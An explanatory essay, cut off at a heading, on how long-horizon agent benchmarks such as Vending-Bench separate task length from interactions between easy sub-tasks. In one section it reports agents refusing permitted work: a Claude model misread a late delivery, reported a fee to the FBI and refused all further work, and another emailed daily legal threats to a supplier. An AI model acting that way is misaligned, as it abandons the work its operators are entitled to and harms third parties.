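# Sub-task scores and interaction effects in long-horizon agent benchmarks

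## Length, difficulty and interaction in agent benchmarks

Long-horizon agent benchmarks test AI systems on a single task that takes many steps, such as extending a program or running a simulated shop. Some designers build the long task out of easy parts. They reason that if an agent manages every part but fails the whole, it must have failed because it couldn't sustain the work, not because the work was too difficult. Critics reply that easy parts can be hard to combine. The two sides disagree about what a low score on a long task is evidence of, and an agent can get one in at least four ways.

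### Agents, harnesses and runs

An agent is a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and controls when the run ends. On its own, a model only takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory between calls. It can produce a request to open a web page or run a command, but the harness has to carry out the request and return the result to the model.

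According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), some developers call the instructions and tool descriptions the scaffold and reserve "harness" for the program that handles execution, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense suits testing better because the same model may score differently with a different harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) goes further, arguing that on long tasks, the choice of harness affects scores at least as much as the choice among models of similar ability.

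A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes older benchmarks as static and self-contained, with a fixed input, a single score for the output and an environment that does not react. An agent benchmark uses an environment that does react, such as a copy of a website or a code repository with its tests, and a wrong entry made early in a task is still there much later.

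Booking a business trip within a budget is an example of a task. An instance is one concrete version of a task, with its own data and starting state. In one instance, the traveller lives in Dublin, has to be in Lisbon from Monday evening until Thursday, and can spend €900 in total. Another instance has different cities, different fares and a larger budget. A run, also called a trial, rollout or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one instance. Models vary in their output, so the same agent may book the Lisbon trip correctly on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore make several runs and report how often the agent succeeds. Ideally, they check the state of the environment at the end of each run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, explains this with flight booking. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome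 is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A sub-task is a part of a larger task that has its own goal and that an evaluator can check separately. The trip has four sub-tasks: the outward flight, the return flight, the hotel, and a closing message to the traveller with the total cost and the booking references. Each sub-task takes a number of steps. A step is the smallest unit of work that an experiment scores, so its size depends on the experiment. For example, one evaluator might score every form the agent fills in, while another might score only whole bookings.

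### What makes a task long

Part of the interest in long tasks is commercial. People are often paid for their time, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if an agent's economic value also comes from the length of the tasks it can finish, scores on short tasks may understate progress. Task length also matters for safety, because an agent that goes astray after twenty minutes poses different risks from one that can pursue a project for weeks without supervision. METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, argues in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that task length is useful for forecasting and risk management as well as for benchmarks. Its researchers are also trying to gauge how far AI could speed up AI research itself, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report evaluations of this in *AI R&D-relevant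 model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Benchmarks measure length in different ways. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) finds that some use the time a human expert needs (the basis of METR's "time horizon"), some count the turns or steps a model takes, and some chain milestones on one codebase. It proposes another measure, an estimate of the number of turns that must happen in sequence.

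Counting the agent's actions is the most misleading of these measures, because an agent that reloads a frozen airline page fifty times produces a long record of a short task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish, so that length depends on the task and not on the agent's mistakes.

A long-horizon task needs many steps, with later steps depending on what the agent did earlier. A large volume of independent work does not qualify. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times under the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because a thousand people could share them out. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renamings in a program with a migration that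 starts at the database and works outward. The migration may have fewer stages, but each builds on the last.

Under that definition, dependence between steps is part of what makes a task long-horizon. An evaluator therefore cannot isolate the effect of length simply by removing the dependence, because what remains may be a set of short tasks.

### Four ways to fail

If the agent fails the Lisbon trip, a single step may have been too hard for it. For example, the airline's cheapest fare might exclude a cabin bag, and the only notice of this might be in a dense table of conditions that the agent cannot interpret. It would fail in the same way if an evaluator gave it only the table. Length matters only indirectly here, because a task with more steps is more likely to include one that is too hard. Long tasks in ordinary work may also contain more specialised or ambiguous steps than short ones,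 so scores can decline with length because the steps are harder.

A task can also be hard because it has many steps, even if each one is easy. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets one step right. If *p* is the same at every step, success at one step doesn't affect success at another, and any error ruins the task, then the probability of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. For a task of forty steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 67% of runs. At 98% per step, it succeeds on only 45%, though an evaluator testing single steps might hardly notice the errors. These assumptions are strict, and an agent that notices and corrects an error, such as a wrong date, will succeed more often than the formula implies.

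The third reason is that the steps affect one another. Suppose the agent has a €900 budget and finds a convenient pair of flights for €520 and a suitable hotel for €450 for the three nights. Each booking succeeds when judged separately, because the flights arrive and leave on the right days, the hotel has a room, and neither costs more than €900. Together they cost €970. A less convenient pair of flights at €410 would have reduced the total to €860, but no test of the flight sub-task alone would have given the agent a reason to prefer it. A shared budget creates this problem even for an agent that makes no mistakes.

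Other interactions begin when an error in one sub-task carries over into the next. If an agent books the outward flight for the wrong day and copies the date from the flight confirmation into the hotel form, the two bookings will match but both will be wrong. A later sub-task can also help the agent find an earlier error, as when the hotel form requires an arrival time and the agent notices the wrong date while checking the flight confirmation. Some decisions arise only when the agent plans the whole trip, such as whether to price the hotel before paying for the flights. An evaluator who assigns the sub-tasks one by one has already made that decision. Combining tasks can add actions too, and Wang and colleagues allow for the extra steps an agent needs to switch between goals and check that earlier work still stands.

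Length itself may also make each step harder. A model works from its context, the text that the harness passes to it at each call. By the time the agent searches for a hotel, the context may hold thirty pages of fares, seat maps and baggage rules, with the traveller's request for a quiet room somewhere near the top. The agent completes the same search without trouble when it starts fresh, but now the one relevant line sits among thousands of irrelevant ones. A large input can cause the same problem within a single step, for example if the hotel site returns four hundred rooms at once instead of twenty.

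Peng and colleagues group the last two reasons under "history dependence", since in both cases what came before makes later work harder. The two can also be treated separately, because an evaluator can add length without interaction by filling the context with irrelevant pages before the agent starts on the hotel. A borderline case is when the history is full of the model's own mistakes and the model then makes more of them. Sinha and colleagues distinguish this effect from that of a long context as such. It fits better with interaction, because it depends on what the earlier steps produced and not on how much text they left behind.

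Several of the four can occur in the same run. For example, a crowded context can lead the agent to misread the price of the flights, which makes the hotel look affordable and puts the trip over budget. An evaluator who checks only the final total sees a single failure.

### Why the cause matters

If the fare table is the obstacle, a developer can train the model on fare conditions, supply a tool that returns the baggage rules as plain data, or leave that step to a person. Making the other thirty-nine steps more reliable barely helps, because the agent must complete all forty. The success rate for the trip should stay near zero while the skill is missing and may jump once a new model has it.

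When small errors accumulate, an agent needs either to be reliable at every step or to check each step while slips are still easy to correct. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p*^*t*. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*, which is the logarithm of *s* divided by the logarithm of *p*. For a success rate of one half, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step reaches about 69 steps, one at 99.5% about 139, and one at 99.9% about 693. The gain from 99% to 99.5% would look like stagnation on a single-step test, but it doubles the length of task the agent can handle. If accumulation were the only effect, progress on short tasks would be enough to predict performance on long ones.

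When sub-tasks interact, higher scores on each one need not mean better results on the whole task. An agent could get better at booking flights and at booking hotels but still go over the trip's budget, so a forecast from short tasks could be badly wrong. How far an agent gets would depend on how tightly the parts of the work constrain one another. The same agent might process a thousand unrelated expense claims and fail at a trip with four bookings. The remedies are planning and coordination, such as keeping a running total, confirming provisional reservations only when the whole itinerary works, and checking all the dates against one another at the end. Timing also matters because some actions are hard to undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that restoring an agent's own state does not reverse its effects on outside services, so a flight it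 booked would stay booked.

If length itself causes the failures, developers can fix much of the problem in the harness by summarising old pages, moving notes into a file or giving the model a fresh context for each sub-task. Performance might then improve quickly without a new model, or improve as models get better at using long inputs.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a developer splits the trip between a flight agent and a hotel agent, each with a short context. That helps if the thirty pages of fares were the problem, but it probably makes matters worse if the problem was the shared budget, since the hotel agent no longer has the price of the flights unless someone passes it on. Summarising the history carries the same risk, because the summary may omit a figure that a later booking depends on.

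### What the score is supposed to measure

Psychologists faced a form of this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to test things like personality that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the concept to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon, and construct validity as the degree to which the score supports claims about that phenomenon. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the same thing as capabilities.

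*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition for agent benchmarks, called task validity, which requires that an agent be able to solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. If a designer uses the Lisbon trip to test sustained work and agents fail because of the fare table, an agent with the target capability still cannot pass, and the score largely measures how well agents read fare conditions. If the budget is so generous that any flight and any hotel will fit, an agent that doesn't track its spending still passes.

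Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a phenomenon separately and testing how models perform on the relevant sub-tasks alone, so that evaluators don't mistake an unmeasured skill for the one under test. For Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, this would mean testing ordering, pricing and bookkeeping each in isolation. It is an open question whether scores on separate sub-tasks are enough to distinguish the four reasons.

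Sub-task scores can partly explain why an agent fails a long task. Suppose an agent has to plan a trip in four parts and completes each part on 90% of runs when it does that part alone, so it is capable of every part. If the parts had no effect on one another, it should complete the whole trip on about 66% of runs (0.9 to the fourth power). If it completes only 30%, it falls 36 percentage points short. This difference between the actual result on a whole task and the result predicted from the separate scores is the interaction effect. The name is slightly misleading, because the shortfall could come from the shared budget, from thirty pages of old fares in the context, or from both. The four separate scores would be 90% in every case, so they can't distinguish these causes.

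## The claim that simple sub-tasks isolate long-horizon ability, and the objection to it

Calculating the interaction effect for the Lisbon trip required a separate success rate for each of its four parts. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early benchmark that builds a long task out of easy parts, has no such rates. It had language models run a simulated vending machine for weeks or months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson wanted to know why models that did so well on exams and programming contests were not yet doing most remote work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to work over long periods without losing track of what they are doing. METR had found that models gain far less than people do from extra time, but its tasks were pieces of AI research that were difficult as well as long.

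Backlund and Petersson kept the work long and made it simple, which they thought would measure long-term coherence "in a more isolated manner". The agent has to order stock, track it and set prices, and they call each of these sub-tasks very simple. If they are right, a failed business suggests that the agent couldn't keep the work up over time, not that it had trouble with ordering or pricing.

### How the simulation works

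The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and emails them orders that list the products, quantities, delivery address and account number to charge. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. The goods arrive in the agent's storage a few days later. The agent instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person or robot on site, to fill the machine, collect the cash or set prices. Most actions advance the clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also wait for the next day, and every morning it receives a report of what sold. Sales fall if prices are too high, and vary with the weather, month and day of the week.

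Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Much of that was probably repeated text, since the harness passed the model up to 30,000 tokens of recent history at every call. The agent had to rely on its own notes in a scratchpad or a database for anything older. The score was final net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task ran the machine for five hours through a chat window.

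The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have long overtaken them, so the results are out of date. The benchmark's successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the business to a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean days until sales stopped | Mean days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
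| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

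On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more than twice the person's net worth, but it sold nothing in one of its runs. Every model, on average, stopped selling before its runs ended, Sonnet about 82% of the way through and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 13%. The comparison with the person is weak because a single human run can't show how much human results vary. The agents also ran the business for different lengths of time, because messages were limited and agents that used more of them per simulated day had fewer days in which to sell. o3-mini reached 222 simulated days.

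### Whether the sub-tasks were easy

Backlund and Petersson took all their measures (net worth, cash, units sold and tool use) from whole runs and did not score any sub-task alone. For example, they did not give an agent a full storeroom and an empty machine to see how often it restocked correctly, or a list of wholesalers to see how often it placed a valid order.

The sub-tasks were probably easy for the strongest models. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, and it noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human participant missed. But a good run shows that an agent can do the sub-tasks, not how reliably it does them, and even rare errors accumulate over a hundred orders.

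For the weaker models, the claim looks doubtful. Some of them were occasionally unable to order from a wholesaler. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the person did but priced them too low to make much money. Four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within a few days without a sale, so they give little evidence of how the agent would cope months later. These scores partly measure ordering and pricing, which the design was meant to make irrelevant, and net worth alone doesn't show how much those skills affected the results. *AutoVend* argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

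### Whether a long context was the cause

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents might have failed simply because their inputs had grown, since models often do worse with long inputs. If so, sales should have stopped while the memory was still filling up. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and across the nine models, the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped were only weakly correlated (0.167). They concluded that growing input could not be the sole cause.

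The correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days to fill its memory but stopped selling after 25. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models rises to about 0.81. Its mean and lowest net worth match to the cent, and its mean and lowest unit sales are also the same. Five separate runs would be unlikely to produce those matches, so its figures probably come from a single run rather than an average.

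A correlation of 0.81 would not show that long contexts caused the failures either. An agent that uses few messages a day will take more days to fill its memory, and it will also run for more days before failing. This alone could produce the correlation.

Sonnet's 51 days are better evidence, though still not decisive. Once the memory is full, the context stays at about 30,000 tokens. If a context of that size slightly raised the chance of a serious mistake each day, the mistake might well come weeks later. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse, which suggests that length did some harm. Performance also declined with a 10,000-token memory, so there was probably another cause. *Vending-Bench* concludes that the breakdowns are not directly related to the context filling up, but the data support only the weaker claim that a growing context was not the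 whole explanation.

### The order that has not arrived yet

Backlund and Petersson also read the agents' transcripts and found that failures usually began the same way. When the agent places an order, it receives an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it tells the second agent to restock the machine. If the goods haven't arrived yet, the storage is empty and the second agent reports an error. A person could check again that afternoon or wait for the delivery email. The models instead settled on a wrong explanation and acted on it.

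In Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the agent treated the error as a system failure. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and by message 245 it had announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported the charge to the FBI as theft. It then refused all further work until the run ended at message 1,076. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later spent about 1,300 messages writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which have no effect. Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then emailed the wholesaler legal threats every day. In a Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the agent recovered after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed that an email was dated later than its attempt to restock.

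These agents would have passed a test of ordering alone, since their emails named the right details and the goods did come. They would probably have passed a test of restocking too, because it would start with the goods already in storage. Ordering and restocking are both easy, but the agents missed the timing that connects them, and neither test includes the hours between the morning and the delivery.

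That mistake doesn't require a long run, because an agent can make it with its first order, in the first week. Sticking to a false explanation for hundreds of messages looks more like the incoherence that Backlund and Petersson wanted to measure. But in these runs it started with the missed delivery, so we can't tell from the final score how often an agent would have become incoherent without one. There is some evidence that agents also decline for other reasons. Even in its most successful run, o3-mini had periods when it only waited for the next day, without ordering or restocking. All the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days, although some runs had already ended by then, which lowers the average.

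### Why easy parts need not make an easy whole

The objection to the claim can be stated as an argument with three premises:

1. The difficulty of a task depends partly on the relations between its sub-tasks, such as their order, their timing, the resources they share and effects that appear only later.
2. A test of one sub-task alone leaves these relations out, or the evaluator has already dealt with them.
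3. The relations can be difficult even when the task is short.

If all three are true, an agent can solve every sub-task easily and still fail the full task for a reason that has little to do with the task's length.

Organisational psychologists have long accepted something like the first premise. Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) describes tasks in terms of their products, the acts they require and the information cues that guide those acts, and derives three dimensions of complexity from these. Component complexity grows with the number of different acts and cues. Coordinative complexity comes from the relations among them, including which acts must come before others. Dynamic complexity comes from changes in the world that alter what the acts achieve.

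Vending-Bench has little component complexity, which is the sense in which its sub-tasks are simple. It has more coordinative complexity, since restocking has to follow delivery and money spent on stock can't pay the daily fee. Even in its most profitable run, Sonnet failed to coordinate when the machine ran low, ordering new products when it could have restocked from storage. The weather, the seasons and the weekly pattern of sales add dynamic complexity. Testing one sub-task at a time could miss most of the coordinative and dynamic complexity.

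People find this sort of work hard too. Researchers have often used stock-control tasks in the laboratory to show how poorly people understand systems that change over time, according to *Task complexity in individual stock control tasks for laboratory experiments*. Backlund and Petersson, however, remark that simple long-horizon tasks are generally not challenging for humans, and their one human participant did well. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, argue that complexity depends on how many information cues a person must process in parallel. By that standard, the morning of a delivery is more complex than either ordering or restocking, because the agent has to consider simultaneously the expected date, the time of day and whether the delivery email has come.

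### Pure insertion

The second premise resembles an argument that psychologists have had since the nineteenth century. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed a way to time a mental process that nobody could observe directly. For example, a person might press a button as soon as any light comes on, then do a second task in which each colour of light has its own button. The second task takes longer, and Donders would subtract the first time from the second to find how long the extra mental work took.

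The subtraction is valid only if the extra work leaves everything else unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. This could easily be false, because someone who expects to choose between buttons may prepare differently from someone who has only one, so even seeing the light might take a different amount of time. Sternberg (2001) notes in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* that researchers usually don't test the assumption.

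Sternberg also describes a test that needs four tasks: one with only the basic processes, one that adds process B, one that adds process C, and one that adds both. If pure insertion holds, adding B should lengthen the reaction time by the same amount whether or not C is present. Starting with the basic task, adding B and then adding C isn't enough, because the two increases must sum to the total increase even if B and C interfere with each other badly.

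An evaluator could make the same mistake in a vending machine task by adding ordering, then pricing, and recording how much the success rate falls each time. To detect an interaction, the evaluator would also need a version with pricing but no ordering. If the sub-tasks are independent, their success rates multiply, so pricing should reduce the success rate by the same proportion with and without ordering.

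*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) presents a case in which pure insertion failed. Retrieving an object's name did not by itself activate a brain region that responds when people recognise objects, but it strongly changed that region's response to recognising an object. Someone who had studied name retrieval alone would have concluded that the region played no part in it. The paper recommends factorial designs, which vary the components in every combination so that researchers can measure interactions directly.

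The claim that easy sub-tasks isolate long-horizon ability assumes a form of pure insertion, in which ordering and restocking are as easy when they are part of running the business as they are on their own. The brain experiment shows why measuring the parts alone can't settle whether this assumption holds, though it doesn't show that the assumption is false for language models. The delivery failures are a reason to doubt it in this case.

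### Coordination as the ability itself

A defender of Vending-Bench can accept the objection and reply that long-term coherence means coordinating easy parts over time. On this view, an agent that orders goods and then loses track of them between the wholesaler and the shelf shows the weakness the benchmark is meant to detect. If the sub-tasks were unrelated, the benchmark would no longer test this ability. The definition of a long-horizon task also favours this reply, since later steps in such a task must depend on earlier ones.

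The reply is good, but it changes what a low score means. Long-term coherence could mean the ability to coordinate dependent work, in which case the delivery failures count against the agent and the benchmark measures the right thing. It could also mean the ability to work as well in the sixth month as in the first week. Many of those failures would then be irrelevant, because the agent would have made the same mistake in a business that lasted two weeks. Backlund and Petersson's wording allows either reading. They speak of sustained decision-making, which suggests endurance, but they describe the typical failure as a misunderstanding of the state of the business, which could happen at any time.

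The broader definition also leaves unclear whether a better harness makes an agent more coherent. It defines coherence as coordination, which depends partly on the harness. A harness that held back every restocking request until the delivery email arrived would prevent the most common failure without any improvement in the model. *The Agent Board* (2026) treats long-running coordination as something to measure in its own right and proposes WaitBench, a benchmark for comparing harnesses on it. Its survey of existing benchmarks lists Vending-Bench as a test of one agent's long-term coherence.

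The reply also doesn't remove the need to test the sub-tasks. An agent that can't write a valid order will fail under either definition, and that failure isn't caused by poor coordination.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

Backlund and Petersson varied some features of the simulation with GPT-4o mini. With only $100 to start, the agent sold much less. A $5 daily fee ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee did not raise sales, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. None of these changes separates the effect of length from the effect of delivery timing.

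A factorial design could do so. The agent would run the business for either two weeks or six months, with goods arriving either immediately or after a few days. A run would count as a success if the machine was still stocked and selling at the end. Net worth would be a poor measure because a longer run gives the agent more time to earn. The invented success rates below show three possible results.

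| Main obstacle | Two weeks, immediate delivery | Two weeks, delayed delivery | Six months, immediate delivery | Six months, delayed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 95% | 50% | 90% | 47% |
| Length | 95% | 93% | 50% | 49% |
| Delay and length together | 95% | 93% | 90% | 45% |

If delay is the obstacle, the objection is correct for this agent. A defender could still call the missing ability long-term coherence, but a two-week test would measure it almost as well and use far fewer than 25 million tokens a run. If length is the obstacle, Backlund and Petersson's original claim holds up well, because the agent can handle deliveries and still can't keep the business going.

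When the agent fails only with delayed deliveries in a long run, the result is harder to interpret, because a longer run also contains more deliveries. An agent with a constant 3% chance of failing at each delivery would get through two deliveries on 94% of runs but through twenty-five on only 47%, even if it had not deteriorated at all over the six months. The evaluator would therefore have to compare the failure rates at early and later deliveries, and only a rise would show that the agent had become worse at the same work as the run went on.

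## Measuring sub-tasks alone and predicting the score of the whole

Backlund and Petersson didn't test ordering or restocking alone, so their results give no basis for predicting how well the agents should have run the whole business. An evaluator can make such a prediction by testing each sub-task separately and multiplying the success rates, then compare the product with the success rate on full runs. The product is the independence prediction, the success rate the whole would have if every sub-task succeeded as often as it does alone and none affected another. Choosing the split and the budgets is harder than the arithmetic, because a careless split or an unequal budget can produce a gap between the predicted and measured rates that looks just like an interaction.

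### Choosing the sub-tasks

Peng and colleagues advise against dividing a task into sub-tasks by a fixed number of turns. After twenty tool calls, one run of the Lisbon trip may have booked both flights while another is still comparing fares, so the next twenty calls would cover different work in each run.

Multiplying sub-task success rates to predict the score of the whole assumes that the whole needs every sub-task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to twenty sub-tasks in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. On the longest chains, the product of the separate success rates was 41.4%, but the models succeeded on 74.4% of runs. The scoring covered only the last sub-task and the earlier ones it depended on, and successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per sub-task. Wan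 and colleagues name this selective scoring as one likely cause of the gap. They also suggest that success is correlated within a run, since a model that copes with the early sub-tasks tends to cope with the later ones. Nobody has separated the two causes, so the 33-point gap is weak evidence about interaction.

The size of the sub-tasks also affects which errors count as interactions. If the evaluator treats both flights as one sub-task, an agent that confuses their dates gets a lower flight score, and the prediction already includes the error. If each flight is a separate sub-task, the same error counts as an interaction. Both choices are valid, and Peng and colleagues recommend declaring several reasonable splits in advance and calling a conclusion robust only if the score of the whole is above the prediction in every split or below it in every split.

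Splitting a task into sub-tasks can also give the agent the plan. If the instruction for the hotel test is "Book three nights in Lisbon for at most €490", the budget has already been divided, which may be the hardest part of the trip. To check for this effect, an evaluator can run the full task in two versions, one that states only the goal and one that also lists the sub-tasks and their limits. Suppose the predicted success rate is 66%, and the agent succeeds on 30% of runs with the goal alone but on 50% with the list. About 20 of the 36 missing percentage points then come from having to make the plan. The evaluator could also make planning a separate sub-task and test whether the proposed division of the budget leaves enough for both bookings.

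### Starting states and pass tests

The hotel test has to begin with some flights already booked. If the evaluator uses a reference solution with €410 flights, the agent has €490 left and passes easily. But if the agent usually picks the €520 flights in a full run, it will have only €380 left. Its hotel score then comes from a situation it seldom reaches. Peng and colleagues warn that an agent's valid solution to one stage may not fit the state from which the next test starts, so the separate scores could not all come from the same run.

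The starting state for each test should leave out the influence under study and keep everything else. To measure the effect of a crowded context, for example, the hotel test would start with the agent's own flight bookings but without the thirty pages of fares it read to make them. Keeping the full history would hide the effect. The probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If every hotel test begins exactly where one of the agent's successful flight bookings ended, the hotel score is the probability of success given a successful flight booking. Multiplying it by the flight score then has to give the success rate of the whole task, apart from chance.

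A sub-task can be too easy when it is tested from an empty starting state. Sinha and colleagues had models look up a word's number and add it to a running total, one word per turn. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The total starts at zero, so on the first turn the model only has to look up a number. A fairer test of a single turn would start from a total such as −143, so that the model also has to add.

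The test that decides whether an agent passed a sub-task also needs checking. Wan and colleagues accepted a test only if an agent that did nothing failed it, a correct solution passed it, and a deliberately damaged solution failed it. A reviewer who then tried to fool the finished scoring program still found six ways to do it. Small scoring errors compound when the evaluator multiplies sub-task success rates. If each test wrongly rejects 2% of correct results, an agent that never makes a mistake would have a predicted success rate of only 67% on twenty sub-tasks. Peng and colleagues cite an audit of coding benchmarks in which a second judge disagreed with purpose-written tests on 1.4% of attempts and with tests inherited from existing projects on 32.4%.

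### Matching instructions, feedback and budget

The agent should have the same model, harness and tools in both conditions. Instructions are harder to match. In *APIFlow-Bench*, each separate sub-task comes with a description of what has gone wrong and an error message containing a hint, while a chain comes with one condensed goal. Of the 226 chains, 18 were never passed by any model, and in all 18 the scoring checked intermediate steps that the condensed goal didn't mention. Correct solutions existed, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the wording or the models' ability caused the failures. The 74.4% rate excludes these chains, and including them gives 60.9%.

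For the same reason, the model should get the same kind of feedback in the sub-task tests as in the full run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it wasn't. An evaluator who tells the model whether it passed each sub-task, but gives no feedback during the full run, is testing it under different conditions.

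Token budgets cause a less obvious mismatch. Evaluators often limit the total tokens in a run, including text the harness resends to the model at each call. Suppose each of the trip's four sub-tasks takes 20 calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the context. If the harness resends the whole context every time, one sub-task uses 210,000 tokens, and four run separately use 840,000. A single run of 80 calls uses 3.24 million, because the context keeps growing from one sub-task to the next. If the limit were set at the 840,000 tokens that the separate sub-tasks use, the full run would stop after 40 calls, when the agent has booked the flights but hasn't looked at any hotels.

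In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much token limits affect results. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On a set of short cybersecurity exercises, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated 80% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator set the same token limit for the whole attack as for each of its parts, an agent could pass every part and still run out of tokens on the whole.

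The effect of raising the token limit varies with the type of work and the starting limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points. On two software benchmarks, extending the largest limits in common use, about 7 million and 16 million tokens, added only 1.3 and 0.3 points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million, so more tokens do help with software tasks up to a point.

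The safest course is to raise the token limit until success on full runs stops improving, but that can be expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a cheaper guide from the security company Irregular: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the limit rises, then climbs once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Setting the limit where this cost is lowest can still miss late successes, since about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest reporting two comparisons where possible, one with the same limit per sub-task and one with the same total.

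### The product rule

With the separate scores in hand, the evaluator can calculate the prediction. The probability rule used above for the flights and the hotel extends to any number of sub-tasks, and the independence prediction replaces each conditional chance in it with the rate at which the agent completes that sub-task alone. For *n* sub-tasks with separate success rates *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, this gives

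*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the two assumptions behind multiplying a model's success rates on two problems, each measured alone, to predict how often it will solve both in one prompt. The model must be as likely to solve each problem in the combined run as alone, and its success on one must be independent of its success on the other within a run. Either assumption can fail even when the problems come from different subjects.

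For *t* steps with the same success rate *p*, the product is *p*^*t*. Setting this equal to a chosen overall success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives a length of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises the length at *s* = 0.5 about tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

The scores of required sub-tasks need to be multiplied together before they are compared with the score of the whole. On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of successive changes to a codebase, Peng and colleagues report scores of roughly 80% or more when agents attempt the changes separately from correct starting points, and at most 38% when they build on their own earlier work. This difference does not yet show an interaction effect, because no one has combined the separate scores according to how the changes depend on one another. With just four required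 changes at 80% each, the predicted score would already fall to 41%.

Multiplying the sub-task success rates together suits a task with one fixed route. When the agent can retry a failed booking or take different routes to the goal, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how it moves between tested states.

### How many runs are enough

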